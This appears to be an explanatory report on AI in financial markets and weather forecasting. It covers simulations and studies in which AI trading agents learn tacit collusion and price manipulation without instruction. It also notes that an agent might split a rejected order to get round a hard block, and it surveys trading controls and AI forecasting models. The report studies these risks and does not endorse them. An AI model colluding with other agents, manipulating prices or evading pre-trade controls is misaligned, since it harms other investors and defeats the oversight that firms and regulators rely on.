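Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) presented newer research featuring Dou and Goldstein, in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. The earlier example suggests how a speculator could exploit them. It buys 300 shares, which raises the price by 30 cents. Trend-followers then buy 400, which adds another 40 cents. When the speculator sells its 300 shares,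 the price drops by 30 cents but is still 10 cents above what the speculator paid. The speculator makes €30 although nothing about the company has changed. This strategy requires planning, because the first purchase makes sense only if others are likely to follow. It is also more dangerous to a market than the restraint in the 2025 simulations, because it pushes prices away from their true value, whereas restraint only slows their adjustment.

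### Objections to the collusion simulations

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. The objection is fair for the second route, where each program fails to notice a better option, but less convincing for the first, which has the rewards and punishments that hold a human cartel together. The choice of word matters mainly in law, where a case may depend on proof of intent, since other investors lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

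A more serious doubt is whether the algorithms train for long enough to learn to collude. Q-learning has to estimate the value of every action in every situation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that this is especially slow for collusion because a rival that is still choosing at random can't punish anyone, so an algorithm can't learn about cooperation from it. Researchers found that margins at German petrol stations rose after pricing algorithms spread, and the evidence suggests that collusion took a couple of years to develop.

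Financial markets offer far more practice, because trading programs can interact millions of times very quickly, as Han (2022) points out in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*. At 100 rounds a second, a million rounds take less than three hours. Newer methods also need fewer rounds. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) cites work in which a more modern form of reinforcement learning reached collusive prices much sooner than Q-learning. But speed helps market makers more than speculators like those in the Wharton simulations. The simulated speculators learn the asset's true value, and therefore how much they earned, at the end of every round, while real investors may wait months to find out whether they were right about a company.

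In Dou and colleagues' theory, collusion also becomes easier as the number of informed speculators falls. If ten speculators shared the 600 shares in the example, each would earn €36, but one that bought 330 shares instead of 60 would make about €109. It is hard to deter a speculator from breaking ranks for a gain that large. But specialised markets can have few traders. Kirilenko and colleagues found only 16 high-frequency accounts in the E-mini in 2010, when it was one of the busiest futures contracts in the world.

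All the speculators in the main simulations also used the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes cooperation easier. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows how much this can matter, though for sellers setting product prices. Two identical language-model agents that valued future profits highly began to collude after an average of 195 rounds. When one of them faced a Q-learning program instead, lasting collusion did not emerge. Dou and colleagues argue that programs may converge on similar methods on their own. When they let their speculators choose between simpler and more advanced algorithms, all of them sometimes settled on the simpler ones, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading. Real trading firms, however, employ engineers who would look for such an upgrade.

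The biggest gap is between these programs and the ones that firms use. The AFM found no reinforcement learning at the Dutch firms it investigated in 2022, although Dou and colleagues note that Nasdaq now offers an order type based on it. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested language models instead because of doubts about Q-learning's relevance. Dou and colleagues describe their study as a qualitative proof of concept. It shows that programs can reach collusive profits without being told to, but doesn't estimate how often they do so in real markets. No study comparable to the German petrol study has yet shown such collusion among trading firms.

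### Warnings from the Bank of England

In a May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, described how trading programs might come to follow or collude with one another (Hall, 2024). He imagined two programs. "Val" looks for shares that are cheap or expensive relative to their true value. If it does well, investors move their money to similar programs, until the market is efficient in normal times but fragile when something unexpected happens. "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. It might learn to collude with similar programs or, worse, discover that it earns most in a crisis and start to amplify shocks. Hall called his view that trading would become more correlated an intuition, and said that new models might at first make the market more diverse. He also said that he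 was describing possible future programs, not anything he saw in the market at the time.

On 15 October 2025, Hall similarly told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk at that point from the use of AI in financial markets. The journalist Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall still named herding as a possible risk.

The Bank's warnings became more frequent in 2026. In April it rejected the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was running simulations to test for herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that agents could make markets more volatile under stress if they all responded to similar prompts in the same way (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering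 market meltdowns*, 2026). On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a new warning from Hall that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity.

Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* extended its warning about controlling agents to groups of interacting agents. It added that shared technologies and suppliers were tying financial firms more closely to one another. The Bank's committee also examined what could happen to markets when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

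These statements can be reconciled, because Hall's reassurance was about the present and the warnings are about what agents could do. The simulations support the warnings by showing that programs can learn to collude without instructions, language models can produce bubbles, and identical risk rules can turn a fall in prices into a rout. The case is strongest for identical risk rules, which have already contributed to real crashes, and weakest for collusion, where the results depend on assumptions about who is trading and how they learn.

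Whether Hall was right in October 2025 depends on what firms actually run, which simulations can't show. The evidence on this mostly favours him. Even a year later, very few firms in the Bank's survey expected to let agents trade, although the survey may have missed high-frequency firms. Tacit collusion would also be easy to overlook, since it leaves no messages and a slightly wider spread can have many innocent causes.

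Central banks are building a better test. *Project Logos* (2026) was launched on 4 June by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, in partnership with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It will put language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The launch announcement contains no results, and because the project focuses on how agents divide money between investments, it may reveal little about fast market makers or collusion.

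## Controls that stop automated trading

Both trading firms and exchanges have controls on automated trading. A firm tests its program before using it, checks each order before sending it, and can switch the program off. An exchange can pause trading in one share, and in the United States all the exchanges can stop trading together. A firm's own controls act fastest but cover only that firm, so exchanges need pauses to limit the combined effect of many firms' trading.

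### Testing before release

Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, sets the detailed testing rules under MiFID II. Before release, a firm must check that its trading program exchanges messages correctly with the trading venue and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm's systems must also be able to handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. In the United States, people who design or significantly change trading algorithms must register with FINRA, the body that oversees brokers, under a notice listed on FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page.

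Firms have to repeat their tests after a material change. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA lists retraining a learned model among the changes that should make a firm consider new tests, and warns that minor recalibrations can add up to a material change. Suppose a firm retrains a market-making model every week, and each update raises its average quote by 0.1 cents. No single update seems worth testing, but after 20 weeks the quotes are two cents higher, which equals the invented share's entire spread.

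Firms test trading code before it places any orders, so testing can be slow and thorough. But it covers only the conditions the firm thought to try, and it cannot show how rivals will react. It also doesn't help if staff install the tested code incorrectly, as happened at Knight Capital.

### Checks on each order

Pre-trade controls are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the exchange. RTS 6 requires five kinds. Firms choose their own limits, so the ones below are invented, for a share that trades at €10:

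| Control | An order it would block |
|---|---|
| Price collar | A bid of €11, when the limit is 5% from the current price |
| Maximum value | An order worth €500,000, when the limit is €100,000 |
| Maximum volume | An order for 50,000 shares, when the limit is 10,000 |
| Message limit | The 1,001st message in a second, when the limit is 1,000 |
| Execution throttle | The 21st repeat of a trade, when the program must stop after 20 until a person restarts it |

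Fast firms run such checks within microseconds, so they can stop a bad order before it has any effect on the market.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires American brokers with access to an exchange to reject orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The credit and capital limits apply to each customer and to the broker as a whole. This matters because three programs that each stay within a $20,000 limit can together build up a $60,000 position. The broker must keep these financial checks under its exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. ESMA expects European brokers that lend clients their exchange connection to check every client order themselves, even if the client runs its own checks.

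A large order can pass a size limit if the firm checks only the pieces it is split into. Suppose a trader who wants to sell 12,000 shares types 1,200,000, and an execution algorithm splits the order into pieces of 100 shares. Every piece passes a limit of 10,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order as well as the pieces. They should also keep a running total, so that an algorithm stuck in a loop cannot sell more than the trader ordered.

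Firms must have hard blocks, the kind of limit that would have stopped Citigroup's whole order in 2022. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold and preferably make them enter the order again. After the Citigroup error, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU. They found that most firms had them, but practices varied and were not always robust.

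These checks cannot catch a bad decision that looks like an ordinary order, such as a purchase of 100 shares at a normal price because a model wrongly predicts a rise. Strict limits can also block useful orders. If a market maker's collar rejects bids more than 3% below the price a minute ago, and the market falls 4% within that minute, the collar blocks bids at the new price when sellers need them. ESMA considers it good practice to adjust the limits during the day where feasible.

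### Kill switches

RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The trader or the independent risk staff can then stop one algorithm, or stop its trading in a single share or for a single client. If that isn't enough, they can use the firm's kill switch.

If an alert takes five seconds to appear, a program sending 1,000 orders a second will have sent 5,000 by then, and it will send another 30,000 if a person takes half a minute to decide whether to stop it. The person must also be willing to stop the program. Knight Capital's staff tried to repair theirs while it kept trading.

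A kill switch stops a trading program but cannot reverse its trades. If the program has bought 2,000 shares, the firm still owns them but no longer has the program managing them. Market makers can also harm everyone else in the market if many of them stop trading at once, as in 2010.

A firm that rents its trading algorithm needs to be able to switch it off without the supplier's help. ESMA expects the contract to let the firm suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent.

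### Price bands for single shares

American exchanges must reject trades outside a moving price band, under a system called limit up-limit down. The middle of the band is roughly the average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band extends 5% either way for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

If a large company's share has averaged $10, it can trade only between $9.50 and $10.50. If the lowest asking price drops to $9.50 and buyers do not buy all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then restarts it with an auction.

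The bands stop sudden jumps but not steady falls, because they move with the price. A share that loses 0.5% a minute is never much more than 1% below its five-minute average, so it can fall 26% in an hour without reaching a 5% band.

European exchanges set their own pauses, which can miss fast falls too. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) examined sudden price drops on the Paris exchange and found that none of them triggered a pause. Market makers under contract to supply liquidity took it instead, which made prices fall further than necessary. The trading records are more than a decade old, so although they are evidence that a pause can be badly designed, they are weaker evidence that today's pauses fail.

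### The halts of 24 August 2015

American price bands had their hardest test on the morning of 24 August 2015. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. These funds hold a collection of shares and trade on an exchange like a single share. The affected products averaged about three five-minute pauses each, although 80% of all such products had none.

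The New York Stock Exchange relied partly on people to open trading, which took longer on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes after the official start, only 38% of its S&P 500 companies had opened, according to an SEC staff research note summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A market maker that buys an underpriced fund normally limits its risk by selling the matching shares at the same time, which is much harder when many of those shares have not started trading. In the first minutes, the number of fund shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the market price was over 90% lower than usual.

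Late openings don't fully explain the price swings, because the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq shares opened on time. Selling was heavy and order books were thin there too.

The bands also failed to pause trading during some of the most dramatic falls. Shares in six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below their previous close soon after the opening, but trading paused in only one of them. At the time, the bands were twice as wide just after the opening, and a price that recovers within 15 seconds does not trigger a pause at any hour.

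### The market-wide circuit breaker

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all American shares when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. A 7% fall stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 13% fall stops it for another 15. Neither rule applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can cause only one halt a day. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

The SEC made these thresholds permanent with *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order that also traces their history. The first version, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators later switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%, but the 2010 crash reached only 9% and did not trigger a halt. They lowered that threshold to 7% in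 2012.

On 24 August 2015 the circuit breaker would probably have triggered if the index had used current prices for every share. Instead, the index used Friday's closing price for any share that had not yet opened on its main exchange. If half the index by value has fallen 8% and the other half has not opened, an index calculated this way falls only 4%. The official index fell 5.2% that morning, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%.

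The breaker reacts quickly to the index, which updates once a second during market hours. The futures market was slower in March 2020 because the Chicago exchange's staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and then halted trading by hand, which took about a minute each time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Some 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays. The coordinated halts also do not apply before the market opens or in extended evening hours. The trading firm Optiver wants to change this, as it explains in *Market-wide circuit breakers*.

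### Whether pauses calm the market

The best evidence on the current American rules comes from March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered the 7% halt four times:

| Day in March 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the index | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The working group, made up of exchanges, broker regulators, and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. It cited smaller second-to-second price movements once trading had settled.

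The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three halts began within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices normally move most just after the opening and settle as the day goes on, with or without a halt. Some shares' prices moved more after trading resumed.

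The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, was more positive in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers found that selling pressure eased on average after the halts, although Investment Executive reports that they also found wider spreads. The SEC's more cautious conclusion is safer to rely on, because the federation's members run the exchanges that impose these halts.

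Trading pauses in individual stocks also became common in March 2020. More than 28% of the companies on the two main American exchanges had at least one that month, compared with 1.4% in January, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*.

The prospect of a halt may also cause selling, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6% and an investor needs cash today. If a halt might begin at any moment, it makes sense to sell now instead of waiting for a better price. When many investors do this, they push the index down to the 7% fall that triggers the halt.

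Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared model markets with and without a circuit breaker. As the price approached the threshold, volatility and trading rose sharply, which made a halt more likely. Their analysis of real market data supported the model's predictions. In an article from MIT Sloan, Chen questioned whether the market needed to pause so often in March 2020, when the pandemic had given investors good reason to sell.

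The working group argued that the 7% and 13% thresholds did not act as magnets, because the index kept falling after the 7% halts and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, since the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. It is slightly stronger evidence about the 13% threshold, which the index approached on 16 March but did not reach.

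China provides the clearest example of market-wide trading halts failing. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after 7%. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the rule that week. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news. After the first halt, shareholders had only a further two-percentage-point fall in which to sell before trading stopped for the day, compared with six points between the first two American thresholds.

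Different kinds of halt can also interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that reached their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the limits' pull on prices became six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates from theory that halts triggered by volatility would attract prices less than halts triggered at a fixed price level. A volatility trigger would still have to avoid stopping the market every time important news arrives.

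### What ESMA expects of algorithms that contain AI

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA's briefing is not binding, and it mostly explains how firms and national supervisors should apply the existing rules to AI. For example, firms must already review their trading systems every year, and ESMA wants supervisors to check that this review covers any AI in those systems.

ESMA also asks firms to set their pre-trade limits for the full range of signals that an algorithm might receive, including those from neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI. A programmer might write a maximum of 500 shares into a hand-written rule. But a neural network might respond to unusual data with a signal to trade 50,000 shares, even if it never did so in testing, and a conventional program could turn that signal straight into orders.

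The most demanding expectation is that trading algorithms should be explainable. A firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how they work, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. FMSB, the industry standards body, argues that there will be practical limits to explaining complex models, and would rather have firms monitor what the models do and limit it independently. FMSB has a good case when the aim is to prevent an oversized order, because a volume limit works whether or not anyone understands the model. An explanation is more useful for predicting how a model will behave in untested conditions.

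The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI-based trading as high-risk, a category that carries strict obligations. The list of high-risk uses is open to review every year.

### Breeden's proposals for AI agents

Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in a June 2026 speech whether markets need further guardrails that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The speech, *Agents of change*, given at a central banking conference in Portugal, compared these guardrails to circuit breakers and kill switches. Breeden presented them as an idea to explore, and did not propose a threshold or say who would operate them.

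Breeden also said that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". A committee that advises the CFTC had suggested that a high-frequency system could require human approval or supervision only above a monetary threshold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets* (2025). If only one order in a thousand exceeded the threshold, the market-making program described earlier would need about eight minutes of approvals a day instead of 139 hours. The threshold would also have to apply to running totals, or the program could do the same damage through many small orders.

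A market-wide kill switch for AI would be harder to build than an ordinary circuit breaker, because it would have to identify which orders came from AI, while a circuit breaker stops all trading. European exchanges can already identify the algorithm behind an order, but not necessarily whether it contains AI. Stopping only AI agents would also remove any that were buying. If traders expected such a stop, they might rush to sell before it, as they do before an ordinary halt.

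The Bank's simulations with other central banks could test some of these ideas before they are tried in a real market. Breeden said that, besides looking for herding, the researchers could examine whether guardrails are needed and whether agents' goals could include the public interest. For instance, an agent that sells heavily into a falling market might lose part of its reward.

The Bank may also run a stress test. Its system-wide exercises examine how banks, funds and other firms would respond to a crisis and to one another, which a test of a single bank cannot show. The current exercise covers private markets and will finish in 2027. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next, but the Bank has not decided, according to anonymous sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

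### Whether existing rules are enough

Breeden's speech was a change of position for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks could handle the risks of AI, Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. Many in the industry still think existing frameworks can. FMSB sees no clear need for separate AI rules, because price collars, order limits and position limits sit outside the model and restrict whatever it produces. It also warns that any legal distinction between AI and other statistical methods could soon be out of date. In December 2024, CFTC staff also advised firms that existing rules still apply when they use AI.

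This argument is convincing for errors inside one firm, and some existing guidance fits agents well. ESMA says traders must not get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones, which an agent might try if its only instruction were to complete the sale.

The argument is weaker when each order is harmless on its own. If 50 firms each sell €10 million of shares within their own limits, the market has to absorb €500 million, and no firm's checks cover the total. Only the exchanges' trading pauses are triggered by the combined selling, and only after prices have fallen. FMSB does not address such interactions between autonomous systems, on the grounds that they do not yet happen in financial markets, while Breeden wants to prepare for them.

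Pre-trade controls may also fail to stop market manipulation, because each order in a manipulative scheme can have a normal price and size. The Congressional Research Service describes a simulation in which a trading model learned to push prices up with heavy buying and down with heavy selling, although its developer had not programmed it to manipulate the market. The model did this only when its trades could move prices. American law generally requires proof that a manipulator intended to create an artificial price, a standard that is difficult to apply to a program.

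## How AI weather models make a forecast

A weather service can let a model run for minutes or hours, so AI weather models can be much larger than the trading networks that process order-book data. One model from ECMWF, the European weather centre, has 229 million parameters (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*), compared with 3.1 million for the largest trading network in the earlier comparison. AI models still produce forecasts far faster than the physics-based models that weather services have relied on for decades.

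### Solving equations or learning from the past

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It calculates how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. One small part of the work is the heat that wind carries between boxes. If the wind blows at 10 metres a second from a box 9 km away that is 1°C warmer, then in five minutes (300 seconds) the temperature rises by about:

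10 × (1 / 9,000) × 300 = 0.33°C

The full equations also cover pressure, the Earth's rotation and the heat that condensing water releases. Models approximate anything smaller than a box, such as a single cloud. ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has about 6.6 million grid points around the globe, spaced 9 km apart.

Most AI weather models contain no such equations. They learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with an earlier version of the IFS. Lang and colleagues used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The finer of their two versions represents the weather at 542,080 points. Each point has six quantities at each of 13 heights and eight more at or near the surface, which makes about 47 million numbers. The model takes the weather now and six hours ago and predicts the weather six hours ahead. Training compares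 the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as the new input. A 15-day forecast needs 60 of these six-hour steps, and an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second. Lang and colleagues therefore trained the model in stages. They trained it first on single steps, for 300,000 rounds of adjustment, then on pairs of steps, and eventually on chains of 12, which cover three days. In the last stage they used recent weather data from ECMWF's daily operations. Training the finer version took about seven days on 128 graphics processors.

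The model predicts a change and adds it to the previous state. To move a storm, it therefore has to erase the storm from the old position as well as draw it in the new one, and anything left behind affects the next step. Lang and colleagues reduced this problem by blurring the previous state before adding the change.

### Where the starting state comes from

Every forecast needs an estimate of the present weather everywhere, including places without instruments. ECMWF (2025) starts its operational Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) from the same estimate as its physics-based model, the IFS. A recent short forecast from a physics-based model supplies a first guess, and software corrects it with around 60 million observations. If the first guess for a town is 20°C, a thermometer there reads 22°C and both are equally reliable, the estimate is 21°C. The real calculation does this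 for the whole atmosphere at once.

Most operational AI models still depend on physics-based software, and a change in that software can make their forecasts worse. ECMWF's major upgrade of the IFS, prepared for 2026, changed the starting estimates. The first version of AIFS had learned the peculiarities of the old estimates, and with the new ones its errors in temperatures near the ground were up to 20% larger, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*.

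ECMWF trained the second version further on about five months of trial data from the upgraded system, which restored most of the lost accuracy. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found temperature errors 30% larger in parts of the Arctic than before the upgrade, although the losses were less evident when they checked the forecasts against observations. Some researchers are now building models that forecast directly from observations, which would remove this dependence.

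### Why squared error blurs extremes

The first generation of AI weather models produced a single forecast, and their training minimised the squared error. Suppose the wind at a port tomorrow will be either 40 or 10 metres a second, with equal chances, depending on which side of the port a storm passes:

| Forecast (m/s) | Squared error if the wind is 40 | Squared error if the wind is 10 | Average |
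|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 900 | 450 |
| 25 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| 10 | 900 | 0 | 450 |

The best single answer is 25 meters per second, although the wind will certainly not blow at that speed. This is about 56 miles an hour, well below the 74 that defines a hurricane, so a map of the forecast would show no hurricane-force wind at the port. A family using the map to decide whether to evacuate would not learn what matters most to them, that the port has a 50% chance of hurricane-force wind.

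Training on squared error also blurs the shape of storms. A sharply drawn storm in slightly the wrong place counts as two errors, one where the model put it and one where it really was. A weaker storm spread over both places gives a smaller squared error. The blurring gets worse further ahead, because the storm's position becomes less certain. In Lang and colleagues' maps, a version of AIFS trained on squared error had less fine detail on day 10 than on day 1, while the IFS kept its detail.

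A less blurred forecast can therefore get a worse score. Chantry and colleagues made the second version of the single AIFS forecast less smooth and accepted slightly larger squared errors, because they considered the result more useful.

### A score for a set of forecasts

An ensemble can include both possible winds, but training then needs a score that rewards it for doing so. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

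CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is the actual outcome, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn independently from the ensemble, and E means the average. The first term measures how far the forecasts are from the outcome. The second lowers the score according to how much the forecasts differ from each other. A lower score is better.

Suppose the ensemble is {10, 40} and the wind turns out to be 40. The two forecasts miss by 30 and 0, an average of 15. Two random draws from the ensemble are equally likely to be (10, 10), (10, 40), (40, 10) or (40, 40), so they differ by an average of 15. The score is the average miss minus half that difference, or 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. A single forecast of 25 misses by 15 and has no spread to subtract, so it scores 15.

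| Forecast | CRPS if the wind is 40 | CRPS if the wind is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 only | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 only | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| {10, 40} | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Forecasting only the strong wind scores no better on average than the blurred answer. Adding spread for its own sake doesn't help either. If the wind were certain to be 40, the ensemble {10, 40} would score 7.5, while a forecast of 40 would score 0.

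Lang and colleagues trained their finer version with just two forecasts at a time to save computing power. The ordinary scoring formula penalizes such a small ensemble too heavily, because it includes each forecast's zero distance from itself and so understates the spread. A standard correction removes those zeros, but if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, the other can then take any value without worsening the score. If the true value is 40, for example, {10, 40} and {400, 40} both score 0. The researchers therefore used 95% of the corrected score and 5% of the ordinary one, which gives the first ensemble a score of 0.375 and the absurd second one 4.5.

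### Generating many possible futures

A program that always gives the same answer to the same input needs some source of variety to produce an ensemble. GenCast, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators. In training, the network sees real weather maps with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains how GenCast then makes a forecast:

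1. It starts with pure noise in place of the next weather map.
2. It removes the noise little by little, guided by the two most recent weather maps, until a plausible new map remains.
3. It uses that map as an input for the next step, and repeats the process until the forecast is complete.
4. It starts again with different noise to make another member of the ensemble.

In the port example, one ensemble member might have a wind of 40 and another a wind of 10, and no member has to have the average of 25. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) reported in *GenCast* that the model takes 12-hour steps and generates 15-day forecasts in 8 minutes. The model did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 measures.

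Google's later model, FGN, also known as WeatherNext 2, makes forecasts without repeatedly removing noise. It combines four separately trained networks and feeds random variations into each. Training with the CRPS makes the networks turn those variations into plausible differences in the weather. ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS uses random numbers in a similar way. By September 2026, Google was showing forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3.

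FGN's training scores each place and each quantity separately, so a model could in principle score well with maps that make no physical sense, such as violent winds around a storm centre with hardly any drop in pressure. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked for this in tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons). After they removed differences in the overall strength of wind and pressure, FGN reproduced the link between wind and pressure found in ECMWF's data.

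### What ECMWF and NOAA have put into service

ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, alongside the IFS. In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, followed in December 2025. It built its AI Global Forecast System (AIGFS) by giving DeepMind's GraphCast model further training, partly on NOAA's own data. The gains and costs below are the agencies' own figures:

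| System | Start | Forecasts per run | Reported skill | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | February 2025 | 1 | Up to 20% better than physics-based models on many measures | About a thousandth of the energy |
| AIFS ENS | July 2025 | 51 | Up to 20% better on many measures, including surface temperature | About a thousandth of the energy, over 10 times faster |
| AIGFS | December 2025 | 1 | Better than NOAA's physics-based model for many large weather patterns | 0.3% of the computing |
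| AIGEFS | December 2025 | 31 | Comparable to NOAA's physics-based ensemble | 9% of the computing |
| HGEFS | December 2025 | 62 | Better than either ensemble alone on most measures | Needs both ensembles |

The 20% is a maximum. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS errors were 5% to 15% lower than those of the IFS for most quantities, on forecasts of up to 15 days. Rain forecasts improved by up to a day, so a six-day forecast could be as good as a five-day forecast had been.

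NOAA's announcement, published in WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), is less clear about its AI ensemble, AIGEFS. It states that the system extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours, but also that its skill is comparable to that of the existing ensemble. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (2025), a summary by the developers Wang, Cui and colleagues, reports only comparable performance, which is the safer claim to use.

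AI models use less computing partly because their grids are coarser. AIFS's grid points are roughly 30 km apart, and it has about a twelfth as many as the IFS. NOAA's 0.3% figure also comes from comparing a coarser AI model with a physics-based model on a 13 km grid. The 9% figure for AIGEFS comes from comparing ensembles of the same resolution, so it is a better guide to how much the method itself reduces computing. None of these figures includes training or the physics-based work that produces the starting state.

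The AI model AIGFS takes about 40 minutes to produce a 16-day forecast, four times faster than its physics-based counterpart. This speed matters at the National Hurricane Center, where the main American physics-based model finishes an hour too late for the official forecast.

ECMWF launched the second version of AIFS on 12 May 2026, with its first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover (ECMWF, 2026). Clare and colleagues found that its wave height errors were around 10% smaller than those of the upgraded IFS. The AI ensemble also gained simple physical limits that the single forecast already had, such as preventing negative rainfall. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that such limits had substantially improved the single model's rain forecasts.

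### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Average scores are a poor guide to how a model performs on the rare days when a forecast matters most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the IFS. They tested the models on weather more extreme than anything in the training data for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points and times.

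The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length, with the largest gap in forecasts a few days ahead. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts could not go far beyond the most extreme value in the training data. The models also tended to miss the same events, so agreement among them would be only weak evidence that a forecast was right.

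Two later studies argue that the comparison was unfair. All three AI models gave a blurred average, while HRES gave one possible future in full detail. In the port example, 25 is the best single forecast by squared error. But judged only on the days when the wind reached 40, it is always 15 too low. A forecaster who always predicted 40 would look perfect on those days. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

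Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran further tests that also counted false alarms. HRES still performed better, even when they shifted the forecasts up or down to allow for a model that underpredicted or overpredicted extremes. So the choice of days can't explain the whole result.

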